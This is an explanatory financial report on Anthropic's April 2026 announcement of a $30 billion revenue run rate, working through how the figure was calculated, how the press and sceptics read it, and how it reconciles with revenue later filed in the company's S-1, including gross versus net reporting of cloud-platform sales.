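# Anthropic's $30 billion revenue run rate of April 2026: how to check it and what it shows

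## What Anthropic announced on April 6, 2026

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that makes the Claude models. Former leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. On April 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue, is sales from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. Anthropic had never taken in close to $30 billion in an actual year.

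The same day, a technology news site reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. Outsiders had little information to check either statement because Anthropic was still a private company. It made its accounts public only in October 2026, when it registered to sell shares on the stock market.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI sell

Both companies sell the use of AI models. Developers and businesses can connect their own programs to a model through an interface called an API and pay by the token, a fragment of a word. In *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Lauricella that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later in 2026, costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written. A job in which the model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 costs the customer 75 cents. These charges can add up quickly when programs send the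 requests. Lauricella mentioned corporations that complained of going from nothing to $10 million in spending because the bill depended on what their individual developers were doing.

Both companies also sell fixed-price subscriptions. OpenAI (2026) reported more than 50 million ChatGPT subscribers at the end of March, along with an advertising trial. Anthropic sells subscriptions to Claude for office work and to Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software.

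Finally, customers can buy models through a cloud platform, the computing service of a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The customer pays the platform, which keeps a share. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through these three companies' marketplaces, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article about the registration document.

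Anthropic gets a larger share of its revenue from business customers than OpenAI does. OpenAI put that share at just over 40% of its revenue in March, and Rolfes put it at roughly 80% of Anthropic's.

### The wording of the post

Anthropic (2026) published the $30 billion figure in a post announcing an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for several gigawatts of capacity on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, starting in 2027. It mentioned revenue in the third paragraph, as evidence of the demand the chips would serve. Anthropic wrote that its run rate had "surpassed $30 billion", compared with about $9 billion when 2025 ended. The $30 billion is a minimum and the $9 billion is rounded, so run-rate revenue had grown by a factor of roughly 3.3 or more in 96 days.

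In the same paragraph, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million "on an annualized basis", double the count 53 days earlier. On February 12, Anthropic (2026) had announced more than 500 such customers, along with a $30 billion funding round and a run rate of $14 billion.

The customer count is based on annualized spending. If Anthropic multiplies one month by twelve, a business that spent $84,000 in March is included, even if it spends nothing in April. Several reporters left out "annualized". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026), for instance, described the 1,000 customers as spending at least $1 million "each year". The count also gives little information about where the $30 billion comes from. At the $1 million minimum, a thousand customers account for $1 billion, a thirtieth of the run rate. The rest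 could come from a few very large customers or from many small ones, and the post doesn't indicate which. The registration document later showed that the five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic did not explain how it had calculated the run rate or which days or months of sales it had used. It also did not split the figure between usage-based sales and subscriptions, or between direct sales and sales through cloud platforms. In February it had given a run rate of over $2.5 billion for Claude Code, about 18% of the total at the time, but the April post has no new figure for that product.

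Anthropic also did not mention profit. Nolan later reported from the registration document that the company's adjusted operating margin was minus 13% in the quarter that had ended six days before the announcement. It was losing 13 cents on each dollar of sales, even before counting employees' stock awards and certain charitable contributions. Readers in April could not have known this, or that the margin would turn positive in the next quarter.

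### Run rate and a year's revenue

The first press account, a Bloomberg story that ran in the Miami Herald as *Anthropic tops $30 billion run rate, seals deal with Broadcom*, explained that a run rate projects current sales over a full year. Companies typically multiply the latest month's revenue by twelve, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read blog on AI. This may not be Anthropic's exact formula, but it is enough to show how a run rate differs from a year's revenue.

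A hypothetical company opens in January and sells $1 million of its product that month. Its sales rise by $1 million every month, reaching $12 million in December. Its revenue for the year is the sum of the monthly sales, $78 million. Its run rate in December is that month's $12 million times 12, or $144 million. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because sales grew during the year. If sales had been flat, the two figures would be equal. If sales then stay at $12 million a month, the company will take in $144 million the following year. It will take in more if sales keep rising and less if customers leave.

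Similarly, Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was probably below $5 billion, little more than half of the $9 billion run rate that served as the starting point in April. Revenue was $1.2 billion in the first half of the year, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives $1.4 billion for the next three months. The $9 billion run rate at the end of December means $750 million a month. Even if Anthropic had sold at that pace throughout the last quarter, which is a generous assumption for a company growing so fast, the quarter would have brought in $2.25 billion and the year $4.85 billion.

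How well a run rate predicts the next twelve months depends on what the company sells. With yearly subscriptions, most of this month's customers are under contract to pay next month too. Customers who pay by usage have made no such commitment, and Rolfes called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". A single unusual month can also distort a run rate. Willison cited a report in Axios, a US news site, that a company had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had set no usage limits for its employees. The report relies on one unnamed consultant, but if it is true, multiplying that month's bill by twelve would add $6 billion to the run rate. Any large one-off bill would inflate the figure in the same way.

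### What a private company has to publish

Anthropic could choose which figures to announce because US law required it to disclose very little. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, explains that a company selling shares to the public must normally register them and give investors a prospectus with audited financial statements. A company that raises money privately under certain exemptions has to file a short notice at most. It doesn't have to publish its revenue, and if it does, it can choose which measure to use and when to publish it.

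That freedom does not make the number false. Willison argued that Anthropic had two strong reasons to be truthful. It put such figures in announcements of funding rounds, where lying to investors would be securities fraud, and the real numbers would come out once the company went public. The first reason applies better to the $14 billion figure from February and the $47 billion figure from May than to the $30 billion figure, which Anthropic announced with a chip deal. The second applies to all three. Both are reasons to doubt that Anthropic made the figure up, but it could still have chosen a true figure that made it look good.

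Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26, more than six months after the April post, although parts of drafts had leaked earlier. A company files an S-1 with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. According to the SEC's guidance, the financial statements in an S-1 must follow set rules on form and content, and the company must add any other information needed to keep its disclosures from being misleading. This report calls the revenue in an S-1 "filed revenue". It covers a past period with a fixed beginning and end, and Anthropic's was $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026.

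The document also included information that Rolfes had listed as missing while Anthropic was private, such as its cash flow and how much it depended on its largest customers. On the standard measure, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of convertible notes it had issued.

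A company writes its own S-1. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2 to add third-quarter results, states on its cover that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. The audit, the accounting rules and the legal penalties for misstatement give the filing its authority.

### How the press read the figure

Most of the first reports did not mention OpenAI's revenue. Bloomberg and SiliconANGLE reported the $30 billion in the context of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk after a standoff over the limits it places on the use of its models. Anthropic had warned that the designation could cost it billions of dollars, and both outlets took the new figure as a sign that the damage was smaller than feared. That is a reasonable reading of sales up to then, but the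 figure is weaker evidence about the more than 100 business customers who, according to Anthropic's lawyer, had voiced doubts about staying, because customers who are still deciding are still paying. A day later, The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026) attributed the size of the chip deal to the revenue.

The comparison with OpenAI came from outside Anthropic's announcement. On March 31, OpenAI had written that it was generating $2 billion in revenue a month, but it did not annualize the figure. Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*, published on the day of Anthropic's post, multiplied the $2 billion by twelve and compared the resulting $24 billion with Anthropic's $30 billion. Despite its headline, the article said only that Anthropic "appears to have surpassed" OpenAI, and it noted that the two companies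 calculate revenue slightly differently.

The announcement made news because Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI so quickly. Less than three weeks earlier, Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) put OpenAI ahead, $25 billion to $19 billion, and described the $25 billion as what OpenAI was on pace to take in "this year". As that wording shows, reporters can easily turn a run rate into a forecast.

Journalists also disagreed about when Anthropic had passed OpenAI. In June, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) credited the May announcement of $47 billion, rather than the April announcement, with putting Anthropic ahead in reported revenue. By September, Anthropic's run rate was over $65 billion and OpenAI's was over $40 billion, but Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) warned that these figures could not be compared directly. Anthropic counts the full price that a customer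 pays through a cloud platform, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

### Questions to put to the number

A careful reader can take the questions in this order, since the answers to the early ones feed into the later ones.

1. How did Anthropic calculate the $30 billion, and from which period of sales?
2. Does the pace fit the revenue that Anthropic later filed for the months around April?
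3. How much of the figure is money that cloud platforms keep, and how large would it be if Anthropic counted only its own share?
4. On a common basis and for the same weeks, was Anthropic ahead of OpenAI?
5. Which products and customers carried the run rate from $1 billion to $30 billion?
6. Had any company grown this fast at this size before? Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, wrote in April that he could find none "in any industry, in any era".
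7. How much of the money goes on to the suppliers of chips and cloud computing, and what has Anthropic promised to pay them in future years?
8. Did the pace last once the spring was over?
9. What should a reader make of the warning from Axios that AI companies are becoming less open as their revenue climbs?

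## Working out how the run rate was calculated

Anthropic's April post gave no formula, but a reporter had published one two weeks earlier. Muppidi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Revenue Math Comes Into Focus*, a newsletter of the technology news site The Information, attributed it to a person with direct knowledge of Anthropic's finances. In May, Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, the news agency's commentary service, reported the same formula, also from an unnamed source. Willison quoted her wording on his blog. As an equation, it is:

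run-rate revenue = 13 × (usage-based sales of the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription revenue)

Anthropic confirmed the formula in November. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), an article on the financial site 24/7 Wall St., reports that the second amendment to the S-1 sets out the same calculation for a run rate of about $81 billion on October 31. No public document says that Anthropic used the formula for the $30 billion figure. But Anthropic was reportedly using it in March and was still using it in the fall, so it very probably used it on April 6.

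The two multipliers differ because customers pay in two ways. Anthropic can add up usage fees over any number of days, and thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost a year. Subscribers pay monthly, so multiplying their payments by 13 instead of 12 would count one payment too many.

### The sales behind $30 billion

To work the equation backward, a reader needs to know how the $30 billion divides between usage and subscriptions, which Anthropic did not disclose. An 80/20 split is a reasonable assumption. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about $13.1 billion of the $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from business customers who paid by consumption. On that assumption:

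- Usage: $24 billion ÷ 13 = about $1.85 billion in 28 days, or $66 million a day.
- Subscriptions: $6 billion ÷ 12 = $500 million a month.

So the $30 billion is about $2.35 billion of sales multiplied up to a yearly figure. The assumed split hardly affects this result. The sales total is $2.37 billion if 70% comes from usage and $2.33 billion if 90% does.

Muppidi's source said that Anthropic bases the subscription part of the run rate on the number of subscriptions active on the day of the calculation, not on what subscribers paid over the past month. If the monthly value of active subscriptions had grown steadily by 20% during the month to reach $500 million, it would have averaged about $458 million. Annualizing that average would give $5.5 billion instead of $6 billion.

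According to Ehsan's summary of the amendment, Anthropic warns that run-rate revenue is not a forecast, that nobody has independently verified it, and that it can include sales to customers who later turn out to have broken the company's usage policies. Anthropic also warns that holidays can make the figure swing, which matters for the $9 billion at the end of 2025 because the last 28 days of December include Christmas. If businesses halved their use of Claude from December 24 to 31, the period would be missing four normal days of usage fees. In that case, the run rate without the holiday would have been about $10.2 billion, and it would have grown by a factor of 2.9 by April, not 3.3. Outsiders don't know whether there was a dip or how large it was.

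### OpenAI's method

Muppidi's source on OpenAI says the company multiplies its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, without treating subscriptions separately. When subscriptions are steady, the two companies' methods give nearly the same result. Subscriptions of $500 million a month bring in about $460 million in 28 days, and multiplying that by 13 gives $5.98 billion, while Anthropic's method gives $6 billion. If subscriptions are growing, Anthropic's method gives a somewhat higher figure because it counts them on a single day.

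Muppidi rejected speculation on X that Anthropic's calculation was wildly different from OpenAI's or less valid, and the arithmetic supports her. The two companies differ much more in how they count sales through cloud platforms, which affects the revenue figure that goes into the formula.

*OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026), a news item from early March, gives a conflicting account in which OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 12. That covers only 336 days, so it would understate the annual pace by about 8%. If OpenAI had reached its $25 billion that way, multiplying the same revenue by 13 would give $27.1 billion. Muppidi's multiplier of 13 is more likely, since 13 four-week periods make almost exactly a year. It also fits slightly better with OpenAI's statement at the end of March that it was making $2 billion a month. A $25 billion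 run rate implies about $2.1 billion in an average month if the multiplier is 13, and almost $2.3 billion if it is 12.

### How the period moves the result

A 28-day period has an advantage over a calendar month even when sales are flat. A company that sells $80 million every day takes in $2.24 billion in February and $2.48 billion in March. Multiplying these by 12 gives run rates of $26.9 billion and $29.8 billion, so the run rate appears to rise 11% even though daily sales did not change. The 28-day method gives $29.1 billion both times. Every 28-day period also contains the same number of weekends, when offices may use less AI.

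When sales are growing fast, the length of the period matters far more. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in 96 days, or about 1.25% a day if growth was steady. The table shows the same stream of sales annualized in four ways, on the assumption that all sales grew at this rate and that the 28-day method gave exactly $30 billion on April 6. The results are estimates, not Anthropic's data.

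| Sales used | Multiplied by | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Last 7 days | 52 | $34.0 billion |
| Last 28 days | 13 | $30.0 billion |
| March | 12 | $28.0 billion |
| January to March | 4 | $19.6 billion |

All four figures are correct. The quarterly figure is about a third lower than the 28-day one because it gives as much weight to January, when sales were much smaller, as to March. The calculation also gives first-quarter sales of about $4.9 billion, which readers can check against the accounts.

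Published figures also vary with the period annualized. According to the March news item on OpenAI, annualizing only the company's peak final week would have given around $30 billion instead of $25 billion. In a late-May column, *Anthropic's turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, Kwok annualized Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, using the company's projection for the second quarter, and got about $31 billion. Multiplying the projected second quarter alone by four gives nearly $44 billion, and Anthropic announced a run rate of $47 billion the same week the column appeared.

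Kwok called the half-year figure conservative, and it is conservative for judging a valuation. But a figure from an older period isn't always more informative. Muppidi put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at around $4.5 billion, which would have been a poor guide for a supplier deciding how many chips the company could pay for in April 2026. She argued that using annualized revenue may be justified for companies growing this quickly, although total revenue is "what really matters" for those preparing to go public.

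The run rate also depends on the date chosen. At 1.25% a day, a run rate of $30 billion rises by about $375 million a day. In the same illustration, it is $27.8 billion on March 31 and $32.7 billion on April 13, so a one-week gap between the dates of two companies' figures makes a difference of about 9%. Anthropic can recalculate its run rate daily and choose when to publish. The word "surpassed" would remain accurate even if the run rate crossed $30 billion and fell back a week later. The post is also consistent with Anthropic having crossed $30 billion some days before April 6.

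### The client that spent half a billion dollars

Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (May 28, 2026) first reported that an unnamed client's employees had run up a half-billion-dollar Claude bill in one month. Willison multiplied such a bill by twelve to estimate that it would add $6 billion to the run rate. Under Anthropic's own formula, it would add $6.5 billion if all the spending was usage-based and fell within 28 days. If the spending was instead spread evenly over a 31-day month, any 28 days would contain about $450 million of it, which would add $5.9 billion.

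Suppose the client then sets limits and spends almost nothing on Claude for the rest of the year. Anthropic has earned $500 million from the client, but its run rate is around $6 billion higher for a short time. Once those weeks drop out of the 28-day period, the run rate falls by the same amount, even if every other customer spends as before. If Anthropic forgives part of the bill, any run rate it has already published will still include that amount.

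It is unclear whether this happened or whether it affected the April figure. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeated the story five days later and described the spending as accidental, but it cited the same consultant. Axios wrote in late May that the spending was recent, so it more likely affected the $47 billion run rate than the $30 billion one. The amount is also surprisingly large. It would be more than a quarter of Anthropic's usage-based sales in the 28 days to April 6, which came to $1.85 billion under the 80/20 assumption. Still, Anthropic's biggest accounts are large enough to make the story possible. The five largest customers provided 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $185 million a month each, and this client would have spent almost three times that.

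Smaller surges are common. *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, from the corporate card and expense software company Ramp, reports that the biggest spenders' AI costs jump by 50% or more in about one month out of four. Such jumps would mostly cancel out across thousands of customers, but less so when five customers account for a quarter of sales. If each of the five supplied 5% of a $30 billion run rate, a 50% jump at one of them would add $750 million to the run rate.

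A run rate can also overstate a year's revenue when customers use up their budgets early. Kwok cited Uber, whose chief technology officer said that the company had used up its full-year AI budget by April. If a customer spends a $12 million annual budget evenly over the first four months of the year, it pays $3 million a month, which annualizes to $36 million. The customer would have to add $24 million to its budget for that figure to be right.

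### Usage-based sales and recurring revenue

Software companies have long published a similar-looking figure, annual recurring revenue, or ARR. In its strict sense, ARR is the yearly value of subscription contracts in force. A software firm that sells a customer 1,000 seats at $50 a month on a one-year contract has $600,000 of ARR from that customer. The customer owes the money even if half its employees never log in, and it usually can't reduce the bill until the contract ends.

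A business that uses about $46,000 worth of Claude in 28 days adds $600,000 to Anthropic's run rate. But it may spend less, or nothing, in the next 28 days, because it can switch to a cheaper model, send shorter requests or stop altogether. Kahn reports, citing the S-1, that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, under contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Subscription revenue is steadier, but multiplying one month's payments by twelve still assumes that new subscribers replace those who cancel.

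The contracted part of Anthropic's business was much smaller than its run rate. At the end of June, according to Kahn, the company had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, meaning sales that customers had agreed to but Anthropic had not yet delivered. That is about twelve weeks of sales at the $47 billion run rate announced in May, and some of it may not fall due for years. Anthropic has been trying to increase the contracted share by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend and no right to cancel.

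Usage-based selling can also help the company, because a customer that finds more work for Claude can spend more the same day without negotiating a new contract. This is partly why the run rate could rise so quickly. ARR rises and falls more slowly. An investor who values a dollar of Anthropic's run rate like a dollar of contracted software revenue is therefore assuming that customers will keep choosing to spend as much as they did in the last 28 days.

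### What to ask of any run rate

- What did the company multiply? Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, from a marketplace for shares in private companies, notes that some firms annualize recent bookings, which are orders that customers have placed, instead of revenue.
- How many days of sales does the figure cover, and does the multiplier turn them into one year?
- On what date did the period end, and did it include a holiday or an unusually busy week?
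- How much came from the largest customers, and would the figure hold up without their best month?
- How much are customers bound by contract to pay over the next twelve months?
- What does the latest full quarter come to when multiplied by four? A large gap means that the run rate depends heavily on the most recent weeks.

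## Checking the $30 billion against filed revenue

Anthropic's filed revenue for January to March 2026 is $4.731 billion. The run rates it announced over those months imply first-quarter sales of about $4.9 billion, so the $30 billion was close to the company's real pace. In April, however, some of the published figures seemed to contradict each other.

### The sceptics' case

The most persistent critic was Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. Three days after the announcement, he called Anthropic's growth "weird and suspicious" in *AI Is Really Weird*. He divided the run rates by twelve and found that monthly sales must have risen from $750 million in December to about $2.5 billion in the month to April 6. He had looked for businesses using Claude enough to explain the jump and found few.

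He also accused Anthropic of choosing four-week periods that contained product launches. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on February 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on February 17. If customers use a new model heavily at first and then lose interest, run rates calculated from the peaks will be well above what the company earns over a whole quarter.

Zitron's strongest objection was based on a sworn statement. On March 9, Anthropic sued the government over the supply-chain designation, and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, filed a declaration with the court. In the text reproduced by The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, Rao put revenue since the company's first commercial sales at "exceeding $5 billion to date". The next day, in *The Beginning Of History*, Zitron compared this with the run rates published since January 2025. He converted them into monthly sales, filled the gaps with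 low estimates and got a total of $6.66 billion, a third more than $5 billion.

A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed* (2026), made the same point using only the latest run rates. Those rates implied revenue of $750 million each for December and January, $1.17 billion for February and $1.58 billion for March, or $4.25 billion in all. That left less than $750 million of the company's lifetime revenue for the period before December 2025, although its run rate had already reached $5 billion by the end of July 2025. The post compared the run rate to a speedometer and lifetime revenue to an odometer. It concluded that Anthropic was overstating its run rate by 25% to 35%, perhaps by multiplying its best week by 52.

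If Rao's $5 billion covered everything up to March 9, this argument is very hard to answer. Zitron expected the reply that "exceeding" could mean any larger amount, but he thought Anthropic would have given a higher number if the total had been above $5.5 billion. In May, *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (Zitron, 2026) added that a finance chief had no reason to make the business look small while telling a judge how much it stood to lose.

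### Replies before the accounts were public

The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), like Willison, told the sceptics that inventing the revenue would be securities fraud and that the accounts would soon expose it. This is a good argument about motive, but it doesn't resolve the contradiction. Rao would have risked a perjury charge by lying about the $5 billion, so readers had as much legal reason to trust that figure as the $14 billion.

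Reuters Breakingviews reported an explanation that would allow both to be true. Its unnamed source, quoted in a forum thread started by latinodev, said the $5 billion was revenue under US accounting rules from 2023 through December 2025. If so, Rao's figure left out the ten weeks before he signed, when Anthropic's sales were higher than ever.

The rest of the declaration makes this more plausible than the sceptics allowed. Rao compared the $5 billion in revenue with more than $10 billion spent on training and running models and more than $60 billion raised from investors, to show that the company couldn't yet fund itself and would suffer if investors lost confidence. A low revenue figure helped that argument. Rao also estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is hard to reconcile with a business as small as the sceptics imagined.

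Still, "to date" in a document from March 9 would normally mean up to March 9, and the explanation came from an anonymous source. It was reasonable to wait for the S-1, which Zitron himself expected to settle the matter.

### Lifetime revenue in the accounts

The figures below come from the S-1, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The total is this report's own sum.

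| Period | Filed revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4,585 million |
| Total to the end of 2025 | $5,012 million |
| January to March 2026 | $4,731 million |

Anthropic's commercial sales began in 2023, so its lifetime revenue at the end of 2025 was $5.012 billion, $12 million more than the amount Rao gave the court. The run rates suggest a total of about $4.3 billion at the end of November and $6.1 billion at the end of January, so no other month-end fits his wording as well. Breakingviews' source was therefore almost certainly right. By March 9, lifetime revenue had reached about $8 billion, so Rao's statement was true, but his figure was about $3 billion below the latest total.

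The accounts also contradict Zitron's conclusion about 2025. His run rates for that year added up to $3.64 billion, and he took this as evidence that Anthropic hadn't made the $4.5 billion that The Information had reported. The filed figure is 26% higher than his sum. He had deliberately used low estimates for the gaps between announcements, and even a correct run rate soon becomes too low when a company grows this fast.

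The same method had worked better the summer before. In Where's Your Ed At (2025), Zitron used run rates to estimate Anthropic's revenue from January through July at around $1.5 billion. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that filed revenue was $1.163 billion for the first half of the year and $1.382 billion for the third quarter. If about $400 million of the third-quarter total came in July, revenue for the seven months was just under $1.6 billion.

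In the same issue, Zitron ridiculed a forecast that the run rate might reach $9 billion by the end of the year. Subtracting the first three quarters from the filed total for 2025 leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth. According to the figures flyingpenguin collected, the run rate rose from $7 billion in October to $9 billion in December. An average run rate of $8 billion comes to $2 billion a quarter, so the starting point of Anthropic's April comparison is also consistent with the filed revenue.

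### Rebuilding the first quarter

Four run rates are available for the reconstruction. Anthropic published the ones for the end of December, February 12 and April 6. The fourth, $19 billion, first appeared in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026), which attributed it to unnamed people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then confirmed it at an investor conference. *Anthropic is going to be just fine* (Heath, 2026) reports that he said the company had added $6 billion of annualized revenue in February, for a total of over $19 billion. The calculation below dates this figure to February 28.

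Dividing a run rate by 13 gives the approximate sales for the 28 days it is based on. Subscriptions need a slightly different divisor, but the effect is too small to matter here.

| Run rate | Days covered | Sales in those days | Sales per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | December 4 to 31 | $0.69 billion | $24.7 million |
| $14 billion | January 16 to February 12 | $1.08 billion | $38.5 million |
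| $19 billion | February 1 to 28 | $1.46 billion | $52.2 million |
| $30 billion | March 10 to April 6 | $2.31 billion | $82.4 million |

February had exactly 28 days, so it needs no further work. For January and March, the simplest approach is to treat each daily average as the sales on the middle day of its period and assume that sales rose in a straight line between those days.

The middle of January is about 69% of the way from the middle of the December period to the middle of the next one. Moving 69% of the way from $24.7 million to $38.5 million gives $34.1 million a day. The middle of March is about 80% of the way between the middles of the last two periods, which gives $76.3 million a day. The quarter then adds up as follows:

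- January: 31 days at $34.1 million = $1.06 billion
- February: $1.46 billion
- March: 31 days at $76.3 million = $2.37 billion
- Total: $4.89 billion

This is about 3% more than the $4.731 billion that Anthropic filed.

Amodei's remark provides a separate check on January. If Anthropic added $6 billion in February to reach a run rate of $19 billion, its run rate at the end of January was about $13 billion. Sales would then be $1 billion from January 4 to 31 and about $1.09 billion for the full month, only $30 million away from the interpolated figure.

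Zitron did a similar sum in May and got $5.25 billion. He divided the run rates by 12 instead of 13 and assigned the $14 billion to January, the $19 billion to February and the $30 billion to March. But twelve of the 28 days used to calculate the $14 billion were in February, and six of the days used for the $30 billion were in April. Sales were rising every week, so counting later days in earlier months made his total too high. He compared it with the $4.8 billion in first-quarter revenue that The Wall Street Journal had just reported. He accepted that the choice of periods might explain the difference, but he couldn't reconcile either number with Rao's declaration.

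### The margin of error

The dates are the main uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) places the $19 billion in early March, not at the end of February. If the 28 days ended on March 3, the quarter comes to $4.81 billion. If sales also grew by a steady percentage each day instead of in a straight line, it comes to $4.74 billion, almost exactly the filed amount.

The total could also be off in the other direction. It would rise to $5.03 billion if the run rate had already reached $30 billion on March 31. The holiday dip discussed earlier matters much less, since removing it by raising the December run rate from $9 billion to $10.2 billion would add only about $30 million to January.

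A fair estimate is therefore $4.9 billion, give or take $150 million. The filed revenue is at the bottom of that range, which suggests the run rates were slightly ahead of the revenue Anthropic later booked. One likely reason is the single-day count of subscriptions. If subscriptions made up a fifth of the run rate and were growing 20% a month, that count alone would explain about half of the gap.

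Working backward from the filed revenue, with the other three run rates unchanged, gives a run rate of between $27.7 billion and $29.8 billion on April 6, depending on the same choices about dates and growth. The estimate can't be more exact because an extra $1 billion on the April run rate changes first-quarter sales by only about $68 million. So the accounts don't show whether Anthropic had passed $30 billion that day or was still a billion or two short. If it was short, it soon caught up. It filed $11.6 billion in revenue for the second quarter, when a steady $30 billion pace would have produced $7.5 billion.

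### What a false $30 billion would have looked like

An estimate that is 3% off is good evidence for the run rate only if a false one would have given a clearly different result. The table applies the same method to three cases in which the sceptics could have been right.

| Assumption | First-quarter revenue |
|---|---|
| The run rates were correct | $4.9 billion |
| Anthropic multiplied its latest week by 52 each time | $4.3 billion |
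| The true pace in early April was $20 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Every run rate was 25% to 35% too high | $3.6 billion to $3.9 billion |
| Filed revenue | $4.73 billion |

In each of these cases, Anthropic would have had to report at least $450 million less than it did. With the overstatement that flyingpenguin calculated, the gap would have been at least $800 million. This test can therefore rule out an invented number, though it could miss a small exaggeration.

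The accusation about launches also fails. Together, the 28-day periods cover January 16 to February 28 and March 10 to 31, or 66 of the quarter's 90 days. Anthropic could have hidden a slump only in the other 24. If the whole $150 million gap came from those days, sales on those days were about $6 million a day lower than estimated, when daily sales were roughly $30 million to $70 million.

The period behind the $30 billion also contained no launch. It began on March 10, three weeks after Sonnet 4.6 came out, although Zitron wrote that it included two weeks of heavy use after the February releases. His own evidence suggests lasting growth. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, use of Opus 4.6 rose from 524 billion tokens in its first week to over a trillion in the last week of March.

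Zitron also suggested explanations that assumed the sales were real. The new models might be using more tokens for the same work, and some employers were encouraging staff to use as many as they could. Both would affect how long customers keep paying, but the money would still be revenue. He also guessed in May that Anthropic might be taking large prepayments, such as $50 million for a year's tokens, and counting the full amount immediately. US accounting rules don't allow this, because a prepayment becomes revenue only as the company delivers the service. If Anthropic had included large prepayments in its run rates, the run rates would have exceeded its filed revenue by much more than 3%.

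### Audited years and unaudited quarters

The filed figures aren't all equally authoritative. The SEC requires audits of yearly revenue, so outside accountants should have audited those figures, including the $4.585 billion for 2025. The yearly amounts also stayed the same between the private draft and the public filing. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) reported about $400 million for 2024 and $4.6 billion for 2025 from a version Anthropic prepared in June.

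The interim statements for 2026, including the $4.731 billion for the first quarter, are unaudited, as Rijo notes. The check on the $30 billion therefore relies on Anthropic's own quarterly accounts, while the answer to the objection about lifetime revenue relies on audited numbers. Anthropic is legally liable for the quarterly accounts too, and the first-quarter figure had been stable for months. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* cited $4.73 billion over the summer, from documents that Bloomberg had seen.

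Even if the accounts are audited, comparing them with the run rate would not test what Anthropic counts as a sale, because both figures start from that choice. Suppose a customer pays a cloud platform $100 to use Claude and the platform keeps $25. If Anthropic counts the full $100 in both figures, its run rate and its filed revenue will match, even though it receives only $75.

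## Putting sales through cloud platforms on one basis

Anthropic uses gross reporting for cloud sales, which means it counts the full price as revenue. Under net reporting, it would count only what is left after the platform takes its distribution fee. In 2025 that fee averaged about $16 on every $100, not the $25 assumed in the example above. Net reporting would have lowered Anthropic's 2025 revenue by almost 8%.

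### One $100 sale, booked both ways

Suppose a bank buys $100 of Claude tokens through Amazon's cloud. Amazon collects the money, keeps $16 and passes $84 to Anthropic. Suppose also that running the model for this bank costs Anthropic $50, and that the sale has to cover another $24 in salaries, research and rent.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Cost of running the model | $50 | $50 |
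| Gross profit | $50 | $34 |
| Distribution fee | $16 | – |
| Other operating costs | $24 | $24 |
| Operating profit | $10 | $10 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 40% |
| Operating margin | 10% | 12% |

Anthropic makes the same $10 and receives the same cash either way, but the two margins change in opposite directions. Net reporting raises the operating margin because the same profit is a larger share of a smaller revenue figure. It lowers the gross margin because it subtracts the fee before gross profit, while Anthropic subtracts it afterward. The confidential draft of Anthropic's S-1, which Reuters obtained in September, lists the fee under sales, marketing and partner expenses, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' findings. Compared with a company that reports net, Anthropic therefore appears to have both more revenue and a better gross margin.

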